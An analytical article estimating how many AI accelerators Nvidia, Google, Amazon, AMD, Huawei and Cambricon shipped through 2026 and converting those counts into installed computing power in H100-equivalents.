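Epoch AI's overcount of Hopper and undercount of Blackwell suggest that it assigned some Blackwell revenue to Hopper. The excess 300,000 Hoppers would have cost about $8 billion, enough to buy about 220,000 Blackwells. Moving that revenue to Blackwell would fix the Hopper total and close about half of the Blackwell gap. Epoch AI doubts that its split is far off, though, because Nvidia's comments on the 2025 mix were fairly specific.

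Its prices for Blackwell may also be too high, because it used the prices of chips in racks. B200s and B300s outside racks cost slightly less, as does the weaker B100. At the midpoint prices, 2.54 million Blackwells brought in about $100 billion. If Nvidia shipped three million for that sum, the average price was about $33,000, at the bottom of Epoch AI's range for the B200. That is plausible if several large customers got discounts.

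The Hopper revenue is harder to reconcile. Multiplying compute revenue by Hopper's estimated share gives about $126 billion, but Huang said $100 billion. At $25,000 a chip, the price Huang's figures imply, $126 billion would mean five million Hoppers. At about $30,000, it would mean 4.2 million, which he could well have rounded to four million. Epoch AI also considered whether sales of L40s could explain the gap, but they would have had to reach almost $20 billion, which it finds hard to believe. Revenue from servers and software probably explains some of the gap.

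The close match on Hopper is not independent evidence that the model works. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog*, the group fixed a bug in January 2026 that had made its 2024 and 2025 prices too high. The fix pushed the estimated number of Hoppers above Nvidia's disclosed total, so the group raised its price assumptions again. After both changes, the estimate was almost the same as before. The *Changelog* records no such adjustment for Blackwell, so the 15% error there is probably a fairer measure of the model's accuracy.

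Counting dies affects other Nvidia figures from 2025. Manufacturing Dive (2025) reported in March of that year that Nvidia had sold more than 3.6 million Blackwell GPUs to the four largest US cloud companies, nearly triple the number of Hoppers sold in 2024. That figure counts dies, which make up 1.8 million packaged GPUs, only about 1.4 times the number of Hoppers. Many of the 1.8 million must have been orders not yet delivered, because Nvidia's Blackwell revenue through April 2025 was about $35 billion, enough for roughly 940,000 GPUs across all customers.

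Nvidia has since stopped counting dies in at least one product name. In October 2025 it called its coming Rubin rack the NVL144, after the number of dies, but the rack that it reported in November 2026 as having shipped is called the NVL72. Comparing Nvidia's totals for different years therefore requires checking which unit the company was using.

### Chips made for China

Nvidia designed three main chips to comply with US export rules on sales to China. It began shipping the A800 (a version of the A100) and the H800 (a version of the H100) in late 2022, and the US government banned both in October 2023. The H20, a heavily slowed-down Hopper chip, followed in February 2024, and the government blocked it in April 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the three chips made up around 15% of sales during the periods when Nvidia could legally export them.

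The H800 sold for about as much as the H100, so each dollar of revenue represents about the same number of chips. The H20 distorts the count much more because it was cheap and slow. It made up 13% of Nvidia's compute revenue in fiscal 2025, which at $12,200 each implies about 1.1 million chips, in line with analysts' estimates of about one million for 2024. That was roughly a quarter of the flagship chips Nvidia shipped in fiscal 2025.

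H20 shipments added little computing power. Bernstein analysts put the chip's "total processing performance" (trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation) at 2,368. At 8 bits per operation, that is about 300 trillion operations per second, compared with almost 2,000 trillion for an H100. A million H20s therefore have about as much computing power as 150,000 H100s.

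The April 2025 H20 ban noticeably slowed growth in Nvidia's revenue and unit shipments, but barely slowed growth in the computing power it shipped. H20 sales fell by $4 billion in the quarter to July 2025, equivalent to about 350,000 chips, at a time when Nvidia was shipping about a million flagship GPUs a quarter. Those 350,000 chips had the combined speed of only about 50,000 H100s.

Huang's figure of seven million GPUs excludes sales to China. Nvidia had shipped about 1.5 million H20s there by the spring of 2025, plus several hundred thousand A800s and H800s, so the worldwide total by October 2025 was closer to nine million.

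In late 2025, the US government licensed Nvidia to sell the H200, a Hopper chip, in China. But in April 2026, TrendForce cut its forecast of Hopper's share of Nvidia's high-end shipments from 10% to 7% because the timing of H200 deliveries depended on US and Chinese policy, according to I-Connect007's *Rubin Faces Delays; Blackwell to Drive 70%+ of NVIDIA High-End GPU Shipments*. Nvidia assumed no data-center compute revenue from China in its November 2026 outlook, according to Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026).

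### Year by year to 2026

The rough estimates below come from applying Epoch AI's shares and midpoint prices to each fiscal year. The estimate for the last year also assumes that compute made up 82% of data-center revenue in the quarter to January 2026.

| Fiscal year | Roughly the calendar year | Compute revenue ($ billion) | Flagship GPUs (millions) | Compute revenue per GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
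| 2023 | 2022 | 11.3 | 0.9 | $13,000 |
| 2024 | 2023 | 38.9 | 1.5 | $26,000 |
| 2025 | 2024 | 102 | 4.1 | $25,000 |
| 2026 | 2025 | 162 | 4.3 | $38,000 |

Nvidia's shipments of flagship GPUs rose most sharply in fiscal 2025, a year after the big jump in revenue. The revenue increase in fiscal 2024 came about equally from selling more chips and from higher prices.

Nvidia's chip shipments barely rose in fiscal 2026, even though compute revenue grew by more than half. Nvidia lost most of its H20 sales, and Blackwell GPUs cost much more than Hoppers. Excluding the H20, shipments grew from about 3.0 million to 3.9 million. The fiscal 2026 total would be about 4.8 million with Huang's figure of three million Blackwells instead of Epoch AI's 2.54 million.

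*The 1 Number That Shows Why Nvidia Is Not Done Growing* (Duprey, 2026) quotes Epoch AI's estimate that Nvidia shipped 2,957,362 H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025. The estimate is not accurate to seven digits. H100-equivalents measure computing capacity, and the number of actual chips was much smaller. Nvidia's compute revenue of about $51 billion in the quarter to January 2026 would pay for about 1.2 million Blackwell GPUs, each about 2.5 times as fast as an H100.

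The evidence suggests that Nvidia will ship between 5.4 and 8 million high-end GPUs in 2026 as a whole. TrendForce forecast in April that these shipments would grow by almost 26%, according to *輝達Rubin平台出貨延遲 Blackwell平台將占高階GPU出貨逾七成*, a report by Taiwan's UDN. Applying that growth to the 4.3 to 4.8 million shipped in fiscal 2026 gives 5.4 to 6.0 million. Huang also said in October 2025 that Nvidia expected to have sold 20 million Blackwell and Rubin GPUs by the end of 2026. At two GPUs per package, that is ten million packages. Seven million of them would be sold in the fourteen months after his statement, or about six million a year.

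Estimating from revenue gives a higher number. Nvidia's guidance implies about $393 billion of data-center revenue for fiscal 2027. If compute makes up 80% of that, as it did in the quarter to April 2026, Nvidia will ship 6 to 8 million GPUs at the B300's price range. The two forecasts predate most of this year's rise in revenue and may be too low. But the revenue method probably gives too high a number, because compute revenue now includes more processors and specialised inference chips, and Nvidia may have raised its prices to cover more expensive memory. Even eight million would be less than a doubling, so some of the growth in revenue came from higher revenue per chip.

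TrendForce also expected Rubin to make up 22% of high-end shipments in 2026, down from an earlier forecast of 29%, because of delays with new memory, power management and cooling. The 22% forecast now looks too high as well. Nvidia had earned nearly $20 billion from Rubin by late October, which would pay for at most about 460,000 GPUs, even if each sold for the price of a B300 and none of the revenue came from networking equipment. A 22% share would require shipping about 1.2 million by the end of December.

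A count of all Nvidia's units will also overstate flagship shipments by much less in 2026 than it did in 2023. TrendForce expected mid-range and low-end models to make up at least 32% of Nvidia's shipments in 2026, whereas they made up about 60% of TechInsights' 2023 total if Nvidia shipped 1.5 million flagships that year. Nvidia's specialised inference chips may be a new complication. TrendForce expected demand for several hundred thousand of them in 2026 and about twice that in 2027.

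### The years before 2022

Epoch AI's Nvidia series and the TechInsights figures both start in 2022. Chip numbers for 2018 to 2021 have to be estimated from revenue and an assumed price, without the earnings commentary on each chip's share of sales that Epoch AI uses for later years.

The estimated number of chips depends heavily on the price used. Nvidia's compute revenue in fiscal 2022 was about $8 billion, assuming the same 75% share of data-center revenue as in the following year. At the A100's midpoint price of $12,200, that revenue would correspond to about 650,000 flagship GPUs. At $4,100, the average price in TechInsights' 2022 count, it would correspond to 1.9 million GPUs of all kinds.

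The flagship count is more useful for AI, and it can be extended a little further back. In fiscal 2019 and 2020, Nvidia's data-center revenue was about $3 billion a year, nearly all of it from compute. The main flagship was the V100. If its price was between the P100's $5,700 and the A100's $10,000, Nvidia sold at most 300,000 to 500,000 a year. In fiscal 2021, compute revenue of about $5 billion equaled the price of 330,000 to 500,000 A100s.

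These are upper limits, because some of the revenue came from cheaper cards. If the cheaper cards' share of revenue stayed about the same, the number of flagships shipped rose from 300,000–500,000 in fiscal 2019 to about 900,000 in fiscal 2023, or roughly 1.15× to 1.3× a year. Compute revenue grew about 1.4× a year over the same period, so even before ChatGPT, the increase in chip numbers accounted for only part of the revenue growth.

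## Google's TPUs and other companies' chips

Google does not publish how many TPUs it has, and it sold none as hardware until 2026, so analysts could not estimate the number by dividing sales revenue by price. Google used the chips in its own products, such as Search and the Gemini AI models, or rented them out through its cloud. TechInsights' *Google is the third-largest designer of data center processors as of 2023* ranked it third although it had never sold a chip. Analysts therefore estimate what Google pays for TPUs, using the AI revenue that Broadcom, its TPU supplier, reports every quarter.

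### From Broadcom's revenue to a count of TPUs

Broadcom's AI revenue includes networking products as well as the custom accelerators it builds for Google and others. Its managers have said accelerators make up about 65 to 70% of the total. In fiscal 2024, which ended in early November 2024, AI revenue was $12.2 billion, so accelerators brought in $8 to 8.5 billion. Meta, the other main customer that year, paid Broadcom $987 million, a figure that is public because Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, sits on Meta's board. Epoch AI attributes the remaining $7 to 7.5 billion to Google's spending on TPUs.

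Epoch AI then works out what Google pays for one chip, starting from what the chip costs to make. It adds up the silicon that does the arithmetic, the memory, TSMC's work in packaging the two together, and smaller items such as the circuit board and testing. Broadcom's gross margin turns that cost into a price:

price = production cost ÷ (1 − margin)

At a margin of 60%, a chip that costs $1,000 to make sells for $2,500.

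The evidence on the margin is mostly a few remarks to investors. In early 2024 Tan said that custom chips could earn margins close to the whole company's, then about 75%. In 2025 Broadcom said that their margins were lower than those of the rest of its business, and the bank UBS estimated them at 55%. In early 2026 Tan rejected an analyst's suggestion of 45 to 50%, and his answer implied 60 to 65%. Epoch AI estimated about 60%, with a range of 50 to 65%. The number of chips that a given sum buys is proportional to one minus the margin, so the count is about 1.4 times as high at a 50% margin as at 65%.

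| Version | Main use | Cost to make | Median price to Google | Speed (H100 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v4 | Inference | $1,100–1,500 | $3,400 | 0.14 |
| v5e | Inference | $950–1,400 | $2,700 | 0.20 |
| v5p | Training | $2,300–2,900 | $6,000 | 0.46 |
| v6e | Inference | $1,600–1,900 | $4,100 | 0.93 |
| v7 | Training | $4,600–5,500 | $12,000 | 2.3 |

A semiconductor research firm that Epoch AI consulted had nearly the same prices for the v5e, v5p and v6e. It put the v7 at $8,000, but another analyst estimated $13,000 and the news site The Information reported $12,000.

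### How far the 2024 count moves with the mix

A v5p costs more than twice as much as a v5e, so the same money buys fewer than half as many. The table below shows how many chips $7.25 billion, the middle of the range for 2024, would buy if all of it were spent on one version.

| All spending on | TPUs | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| v5e | 2.7 million | 530,000 |
| v5p | 1.2 million | 560,000 |
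| v6e | 1.8 million | 1.6 million |

If Google bought only v5e and v5p chips, the number of TPUs could be between 1.2 and 2.7 million, depending on the mix. Total computing power would hardly change, because the two versions offer almost the same speed per dollar. The v6e offers three times as much speed per dollar, so the date when Google switched to it mainly affects total computing power.

Google doesn't disclose how its TPUs are split among versions. Epoch AI estimates the split from product announcements, industry reports and conversations with experts, who said that TPU production switches quickly from one version to the next, without the long overlaps between Nvidia's generations. Its quarterly estimates from January 2026 add up to about 2.2 million TPUs in calendar 2024: 1.45 million v5e, 520,000 v5p and 210,000 v6e. Their combined computing power equaled that of about 730,000 H100s.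 The v6e made up a tenth of the chips and more than a quarter of the computing power.

Epoch AI revised its model that month after experts commented on the first version, assuming faster switches to new TPU versions and slightly lower margins. According to its changelog, the estimated number of TPUs rose by 5% and their computing power by 36%, while Google's spending, the best-documented input, barely changed. The estimate of computing power therefore depends heavily on when Google switched versions.

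The market research firm Omdia used a similar method and reached a similar sum. In December 2024, it estimated that TPUs accounted for $6 to 9 billion of the $12 billion in AI revenue that Broadcom expected, depending on how much of the total was networking (Omdia, 2024). At the average price in Epoch AI's mix, about $3,600, that would buy 1.7 to 2.5 million chips. The number of TPUs would be lower, because Omdia's figure also includes a substantial number of Meta's chips.

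TechInsights' estimate for 2023 is much harder to reconcile with Epoch AI's. CRN's *Google Was The Third Biggest Data Center Processor Supplier Last Year* (2024) reported that TechInsights counted 2 million TPUs in 2023, and 500,000 accelerators from designers other than Google and Nvidia. Epoch AI's quarterly figures for 2023 total only 1.0 million TPUs, and the upper ends of its quarterly 90% intervals add up to 1.4 million.

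TechInsights also started from Broadcom's revenue, then looked at how Google uses TPUs in its own services and its cloud. Epoch AI's counts and prices imply that Google spent about $2.9 billion on TPUs in 2023. Spread over TechInsights' 2 million chips, that would be about $1,450 each, barely more than a v5e costs to make. TechInsights must have assumed that Google spent more, or counted many smaller chips. Cheaper models probably explain its higher count for Nvidia, but they are less likely to be the reason here because Google has few of them. Epoch AI's figure looks better supported because the spending, production costs and prices are consistent with each other.

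### TPUs before 2022

There is almost no evidence on how many TPUs Google bought before 2022. Google introduced the TPU in 2015 and has published no count since. Epoch AI lists versions released as far back as early 2020, when the v4i came out, but its volume estimates begin with the Broadcom quarter that opened on 31 October 2022. It estimates about 100,000 TPUs for the last two months of that year, equivalent in speed to about 14,000 H100s. These first figures are uncertain, and the January 2026 revision removed the v3, an older version, from the 2022 mix.

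In those two months, TPUs supplied about a fifth of the computing power that Google and Nvidia added between them. If Google's share was also about a fifth in 2018 and 2020, Nvidia's figures alone give about the right growth rate for those years, but nobody has published the figures needed to check Google's share.

### TPU volumes in 2025 and 2026

Broadcom's AI revenue rose to about $20 billion in 2025, including about $13 billion from accelerators. Epoch AI estimates that Google accounted for about $12 billion of the accelerator revenue. It reaches this figure both by applying an estimated 90% share and by assuming that Google's TPU spending grew in line with its total capital spending, which rose about 75%. Other analysts' estimates range from $11 billion to $13 billion. Google received about 2.35 million TPUs between January and early November, when Broadcom's fiscal year ended. That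 was slightly more than in all of 2024, but most were v6e chips, so their total computing power was about three times as high, at 2.2 million H100-equivalents.

Epoch AI's latest estimate is that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, 65% more than in the second. Their total computing power grew more, doubling to 2 million H100-equivalents, because the newer chips are faster. In the third quarter of 2025, shipments were about 780,000 TPUs with 800,000 H100-equivalents of computing power, so the number of chips hardly changed over the year while computing power grew 2.5×. During that year, Google's suppliers switched from the v6e to the v7, which is 2.5 times as fast but costs nearly three times as much, so the extra computing power came from extra spending.

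Broadcom's figures are consistent with this estimate. According to *半導体大手ブロードコム決算に見る｢AI計算資源｣の主役交代* (2026), in the Japanese business magazine Toyo Keizai, Broadcom's AI chip revenue was $16.7 billion in the quarter from May to July 2026, and accelerators made up 73% of it. That is $12.2 billion, enough for about a million v7 chips at $12,000 each. Epoch AI's estimates for the second and third quarters imply about 590,000 TPUs over those three months. The rest of the revenue presumably came from other customers' chips or from TPUs that cost more than that.

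Toyo Keizai also reports that accelerator shipments grew more than 3.5-fold in a year. If TPU units were flat, this can hardly refer to the number of chips, but it matches the growth in accelerator revenue from about $3.4 billion to $12.2 billion.

Subtracting other customers' spending worked well when there were two main customers and one of them had to disclose what it paid. Broadcom now has six. In the May to July quarter the AI developer Anthropic overtook Google as its largest customer, and Broadcom delivered v7 chips in volume to both, so TPU shipments no longer equal the number of TPUs Google owns. Broadcom also began shipping OpenAI's first custom accelerator. In the spring Tan said Broadcom had made a good start on supplying Anthropic with one gigawatt of TPU capacity during 2026, according to Verdict's *Broadcom expands chip deals with Google and Anthropic* (2026). Epoch AI estimates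 that a data center draws about twice the rated power of its chips, so one gigawatt would run about 520,000 v7 chips. Anthropic has arranged for about 3.5 gigawatts more from 2027.

Ghoshal (2026) reported in July, in *Google is selling TPUs so enterprises can run AI on premises*, that Google has started to sell TPUs to outside companies. Google's parent company, Alphabet, told investors that TPU sales contributed meaningfully to the September quarter, according to The Indian Express' *Google unveils new AI chip variants as cloud demand surges*, but it gave no sales volume.

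Counts based on Broadcom's figures will also start to miss some TPUs. For the eighth generation, Google added the Taiwanese firm MediaTek as a second design partner, ending an exclusive arrangement with Broadcom that dated from 2015, according to Tom's Hardware's *Inside Google's TPU V8 strategy*. In *AI Server Compute ASIC Shipments to Triple by 2027* (2026), Counterpoint Research expected MediaTek to handle the inference version but noted that its volume production was running about a year late. However, Broadcom began production shipments of the inference version, the TPU 8i, according to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*. MediaTek's share was probably small up to September 2026 but could be large in 2027.

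Google's new 8i Max puts two chips in one package, so TPU totals may soon depend on whether chips or packages are counted, as Nvidia's Blackwell totals do.

### Trainium2 and a 1.8-fold error

Estimates of chip shipments can be far off when nobody outside the company has a revenue figure to start from, as happened with Amazon's Trainium. In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Amazon had deployed about 2.5 million Trainium2 chips by the end of 2025, and said it was relatively confident that the total was above 2 million. On 5 February Amazon said that more than 1.4 million had "landed". Epoch AI cut its estimate to 1.4 million in March.

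The old estimate started from two very large data centers, in Indiana and Mississippi, that Amazon runs for Anthropic as part of Project Rainier. From satellite images and Amazon's statements, Epoch AI estimated that they held about a million Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025, which may well have been right. The difficulty was extending this to the whole fleet, because Epoch AI had to guess what share of Anthropic's Trainium2 chips were at these sites and what share of all Trainium2 chips Anthropic used. In the version of the calculation it has since published, those shares are 70 to 85% and 60 to 90%, which gives 1.9 million chips, with a range from 1.3 to 2.7 million. The disclosed number is near the bottom of that range.

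If the count for the two sites is right, they held about 74% of all Trainium2 chips, compared with the 58% implied by the midpoints of the two guesses. Amazon had apparently concentrated more of its chips there, for one customer, than the evidence suggested.

Morgan Stanley's February 2025 forecast, based on TSMC's packaging capacity, was much closer. It put Trainium2 production for the year at 1.1 million chips. Epoch AI's revised figures are about 300,000 deliveries in 2024 and 1.1 million in 2025. This is only one case, but it suggests that manufacturing capacity may be a better guide than satellite imagery to shipments of a chip with no published price.

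It is unclear whether "landed" in Amazon's disclosure means delivered or in use, and the figure is probably for early February, not the end of December. Epoch AI thinks this could add an error of about 10%. The disclosure also leaves out Trainium3, which became generally available in December 2025. Morgan Stanley had expected about 180,000 Trainium3 chips that year.

Shipments of Amazon's older Trainium1 and Inferentia chips are much less certain, with estimates for 2024 ranging from 200,000 to a million. Counterpoint Research put Amazon's share of custom-chip shipments that year at 36% and Google's at 64%. With 2.2 million TPUs shipped, Amazon would have shipped about 1.2 million chips of all kinds, which fits the upper end of the range. But an older chip is only about 30% as fast as a Trainium2, so the uncertainty affects estimates of Amazon's computing power far less than estimates of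 how many chips it shipped.

The correction of 1.1 million Trainium2 chips amounted to about 740,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4% of the roughly 20 million that Epoch AI estimated all the designers it covers had sold by the end of 2025. Amazon's figures were off by a factor of 1.8, which is a serious error in estimates of Amazon's chips but has little effect on the world total.

### AMD, the Chinese designers, Meta and Microsoft

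AMD reports data-center revenue but doesn't regularly separate its AI GPUs, sold as Instinct, from its ordinary server processors. But it did say that Instinct revenue passed $5 billion in 2024. At Epoch AI's prices, that is about 480,000 GPUs, including some 44,500 built for El Capitan, a US government supercomputer. AMD shipped only about 310,000 in the first nine months of 2025, when US export controls stopped sales of a version for China and demand for a new model was weak.

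Epoch AI combines other analysts' counts of Huawei's Ascend chips. The analysts mostly agree on 400,000 to 450,000 of the older 910B in 2024, but their estimates for 2025 range from 200,000 chips in total (the US Commerce Department) to about 800,000 (the research firm SemiAnalysis). The Commerce Department may have counted only chips made entirely within China. Epoch AI leans towards SemiAnalysis, whose work is more detailed, and uses 200,000 of the 910B and 600,000 of the faster 910C for 2025.

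Cambricon, a smaller Chinese designer, is the only company here whose annual report gives the number of chips it sold. It sold 117,436 in 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that about 7,000 of these were small, cheap chips for devices outside data centers. The other 110,000 were its main AI chip, up from about 25,000 in 2024. Each is about a quarter as fast as an H100. Bloomberg reports that Cambricon's target for 2026 is 500,000.

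| Designer | Units in 2024 | Units in 2025 | H100-equivalents in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 2.2 million | 2.35 million (to early November) | 2.2 million (to early November) |
| Amazon (Trainium2 only) | 300,000 | 1.1 million | 740,000 |
| AMD | 480,000 | 310,000 (nine months) | 470,000 (nine months) |
| Huawei | 450,000 | 800,000 | 530,000 |
| Cambricon | 25,000 | 110,000 | 29,000 |

Meta said in March 2026 that it had deployed "hundreds of thousands" of its MTIA chips. Most were probably older models with a small fraction of an H100's speed. Microsoft has published too little about its Maia chip for anyone to estimate how many exist. Intel missed its 2024 sales target of $500 million for Gaudi accelerators and seems to have stopped reporting them separately. Epoch AI believes that chips from all the designers it leaves out provide less than 10% of the world's AI computing power.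 It based this judgment on supply-chain evidence, not a count, before OpenAI's chip began to ship.

### How much computing power comes from outside Nvidia

Nvidia accounted for about 65% of the computing power sold in both 2024 and the first nine months of 2025, calculated from Epoch AI's figures with the corrected Trainium2 numbers. Between those periods, Google's share rose from 14% to 20%, while AMD's fell from 11% to 5%. According to Epoch AI, Google ended 2025 with more AI computing power than any other company, and most of its lead came from TPUs.

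Nobody has comparable 2023 figures for all the chip designers, so a comparison going back that far can include only Nvidia and Google. The Nvidia figure for 2026 is a rough estimate from revenue, assuming that compute made up 80% of data-center revenue and came entirely from B300s sold at $43,200 each.

| Third quarter | Nvidia (H100-equivalents) | Google (H100-equivalents) | Nvidia's share of the two | Growth factor, Nvidia | Growth factor, both |
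|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 340,000 | 51,000 | 87% | – | – |
| 2024 | 830,000 | 180,000 | 82% | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| 2025 | 2.4 million | 800,000 | 75% | 2.9 | 3.1 |
| 2026 | about 4.7 million | 2 million | about 70% | 2.0 | 2.1 |

Google's gain in 2026 is less steady than it looks here. In the second quarter of 2026, before TPU shipments doubled, the same calculation gives Nvidia about 80%. The 2026 figure for Nvidia is probably a little low, because some of the revenue came from Rubin chips, which are much faster than the B300.

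Spending understates how much computing capacity Google has added. Google spent about $12 billion on TPUs in 2025, about 7% of Nvidia's compute revenue for roughly the same year, but in the first nine months of 2025 it added 31% as much computing power as Nvidia did. A TPU v7 delivers more than three times as much peak speed per dollar as an Nvidia B300, because Google does much of the design itself and pays Broadcom a lower margin than Nvidia charges its customers.

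Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* puts Nvidia's share of the AI chip market at about 70% and cites a forecast that servers with custom chips will make up 27.8% of AI server shipments in 2026. Counterpoint Research expects custom chips to outnumber data-center GPUs by 2028. Custom chips would still not lead in computing power, because a TPU 8i has less than a third of the peak speed of a Rubin GPU.

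Peak speed may also overstate the capacity of custom chips, at least for agentic inference. Nvidia's Blackwell chips had about 73% of the world's capacity for that work in mid-2026 on Epoch AI's index, compared with 50% of peak computing power, according to a Russian report, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). TPU v7 chips had about 14%. Epoch AI calculates the index from specifications, and when it checked the index against a real model, Kimi K3, Blackwell systems delivered only about half the predicted output.

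### Whether Nvidia's figures alone misstate growth

Nvidia's figures alone slightly overstate the growth in computing capacity in 2023. Between the last quarter of 2022 and the last quarter of 2023, Nvidia's additions of capacity grew about 5.8× and Google's about 4×, so their combined additions grew about 5.5×. Nvidia had the H100 that year, while Google was still making the TPU v5e, which had a fifth of the H100's speed.

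Since the third quarter of 2023, Nvidia's figures alone have understated growth in Nvidia and Google's combined additions of computing capacity, after overstating it earlier. Nvidia's additions grew about 2.4× a year through the third quarter of 2026, compared with about 2.6× for the two companies together. That gap of about 7% a year is smaller than the uncertainty in most of the underlying estimates.

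In the first nine months of 2025, Nvidia added 2.9 times as much computing power as in the same months of 2024, and all six designers together added 2.8 to 2.9 times as much. Google's growth of 4.2× raised the combined figure, and AMD's 1.4× lowered it. The comparison has to use the same designers in both years because Epoch AI's record of Amazon, AMD and Huawei begins in early 2024, when those three made up about a fifth of computing power sold.

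## Turning chip counts into installed computing power

One formula turns chip counts into installed computing power:

installed capacity = Σ (units shipped × peak speed) − capacity retired

Installed computing power is the number of chips of each model multiplied by that model's speed, summed over all models. The numbers of chips come from the earlier counts, and makers publish the speeds, but each chip has several speeds because it works faster on shorter numbers. Nvidia rates the A100 at 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and 624 trillion on 8-bit numbers. It rates the H100 at 989 trillion and 1,979 trillion. These are "dense" speeds. Nvidia's advertising often doubles them by assuming that half of the numbers are zero and can be skipped, so a total that mixes the two kinds is wrong by up to a factor of two.

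### The same chips in 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic

The table converts the rough chip counts for fiscal 2023 and 2024 into computing power. It treats all 900,000 flagship chips of fiscal 2023 as A100s. For fiscal 2024, it uses 1.01 million H100s and 640,000 A100s, the largest number of A100s consistent with Nvidia's revenue.

| Chips | Number | 8-bit operations per second | 16-bit operations per second | H100-equivalents |
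|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100s, fiscal 2023 | 900,000 | 5.6 × 10²⁰ | 2.8 × 10²⁰ | 280,000 |
| A100s, fiscal 2024 | 640,000 | 4.0 × 10²⁰ | 2.0 × 10²⁰ | 200,000 |
| H100s, fiscal 2024 | 1.01 million | 2.0 × 10²¹ | 1.0 × 10²¹ | 1.01 million |
| Total | 2.55 million | 3.0 × 10²¹ | 1.5 × 10²¹ | 1.5 million |

The A100 and H100 each run twice as fast in 8-bit as in 16-bit arithmetic, so the raw total for the same chips is twice as large in 8-bit. The total in H100-equivalents stays the same, because an A100 is worth 0.32 of an H100 in both formats.

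That no longer holds when one of the chips lacks a number format. The A100's 8-bit speed applies only to whole numbers, while the H100 also handles 8-bit floating-point numbers. A model that needs 8-bit floating point has to run on an A100 in 16 bits, at 312 trillion operations per second, so the A100 is worth only 0.16 of an H100. The total in the table would fall from 1.5 million H100-equivalents to 1.25 million.

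The choice between 8-bit and 16-bit units matters even more for the older V100. Its Tensor Cores have no 8-bit mode and reach 125 trillion operations per second at 16 bits. A V100 equals 0.13 of an H100 in 16-bit arithmetic and about half that in 8-bit. A long series in 8-bit units shows up to one extra doubling between 2020 and 2022, when A100s replaced V100s, which makes growth before ChatGPT look faster than it does in a 16-bit series.

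The choice of number format also affects comparisons between the newest chips. Nvidia's B200 runs at about 5,000 trillion operations per second in 8 bits and 10,000 trillion in 4 bits, while the H100 has no 4-bit mode. The B200 therefore counts as 2.5 H100s by the usual 8-bit measure, but as five if its 4-bit speed is compared with the H100's 8-bit speed. Epoch AI uses 8-bit speeds because it understands that the major AI labs now widely use 8-bit numbers for both training and inference. It adds that the choice rarely matters, which is true for recent chips compared at 8 or 16 bits but not for comparisons that include the V100.

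### The February 2025 estimate

In February 2025, Epoch AI estimated the computing power of all the Nvidia data-center GPUs then in service. It did not yet have its own count of chips by model, but it had Nvidia's revenue figures and a dataset of large AI clusters, which listed the number and type of GPUs in each cluster and when the cluster came online.

The researchers multiplied the number of GPUs that came online each month by their price, which they assumed fell 30% a year from launch. The total was about a fifth of what Nvidia's customers had spent. They assumed customers had spent the rest on the same mix of chips, and scaled up their counts to match. They attributed 80% of data-center revenue to chips and shifted the revenue forward three months to allow for the time between sale and first use. They then multiplied each model's count by its 16-bit speed and subtracted the chips they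 expected to have failed by then.

This gave 3.9 × 10²¹ FLOP/s at the end of 2024, or about 4 million H100-equivalents. The stock had grown 2.3× a year since 2019. Epoch AI's 90% intervals are 3.6 to 4.7 × 10²¹ for the total and 2.2× to 2.5× for the growth rate, but it calculated them by resampling the clusters 500 times, so they reflect only the uncertainty from which clusters happen to be in the dataset. Other assumptions matter more for the total, which ranged from 3 to 5 × 10²¹ when Epoch AI varied the yearly price fall from 10% to 40%, or the delay from one month to six. The growth rate changed little, ranging from 2.1×, when the data were grouped by year instead of by quarter, to 2.4×.

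The study also splits the stock by chip generation. The totals below include small amounts of even older chips, and the last column converts the totals using the H100's 16-bit speed.

| End of | Volta (V100) | Ampere (A100) | Hopper (H100, H200) | Total, 10²⁰ FLOP/s | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 0.24 | – | – | 0.26 | 26,000 |
| 2020 | 1.0 | 0.34 | – | 1.4 | 140,000 |
| 2022 | 1.1 | 7.4 | – | 8.5 | 860,000 |
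| 2023 | 0.8 | 8.8 | 4.6 | 14 | 1.4 million |
| 2024 | 0.8 | 8.2 | 30 | 39 | 3.9 million |

A chip generation typically falls below half of total installed computing power about four years after its introduction. Hopper made up 77% of the total at the end of 2024, about two years after its first shipments.

The total for 2024 is more reliable than the totals for earlier years. The Ampere figure for the end of 2022 equals 2.4 million A100s at 312 trillion FLOP/s each. Nvidia's compute revenue for fiscal 2021 to 2023 was about $24 billion, enough to buy only 2 million A100s at $12,200 each, even if Nvidia had sold nothing else. The assumed price fall of 30% a year probably explains most of the excess, since it halves the price in two years and so doubles the number of chips that the same revenue buys. In its later work, Epoch AI estimates that the H100's price falls by only 8 or 9% a year.

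The study almost certainly undercounts chips in 2023. Its Hopper figure for the end of that year is equivalent to about 465,000 GPUs, while Nvidia's revenue suggests that about a million H100s had been sold by late January 2024. The three-month delay explains part of the gap, because sales from the last quarter of 2023 enter the stock only in 2024. Because it counts too many A100s before 2023 and too few H100s during it, the study shows growth of only 1.7× in 2023, the slowest since 2019, although Nvidia's compute revenue more than tripled. It also includes V100s from the first quarter of 2017, before Nvidia had announced the chip. The yearly figures therefore don't reliably show what changed after ChatGPT.

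The estimate also leaves out every other chip designer. Epoch AI warned at the time that TPUs might provide about as much computing power as Nvidia's chips. It later put Google's share of the computing power sold in 2024 at 14%, which suggests that TPUs contribute much less than that.

### The January 2026 dataset

Epoch AI's second estimate starts from chips instead of clusters. It multiplies quarterly counts of each Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei chip model by that model's 8-bit speed. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the total at more than 15 million H100-equivalents, and The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* dates the release to 8 January 2026. The chips would draw more than 10 gigawatts, excluding server and building overheads.

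Measured in H100-equivalents, the total of 15 million is a little under four times the earlier study's, an increase over about a year that comes partly from adding four designers to the count. The increase looks almost eightfold in operations per second, from 3.9 × 10²¹ to about 3 × 10²², because the earlier figure is for 16-bit arithmetic and the newer one is for 8-bit, which doubles the number of operations.

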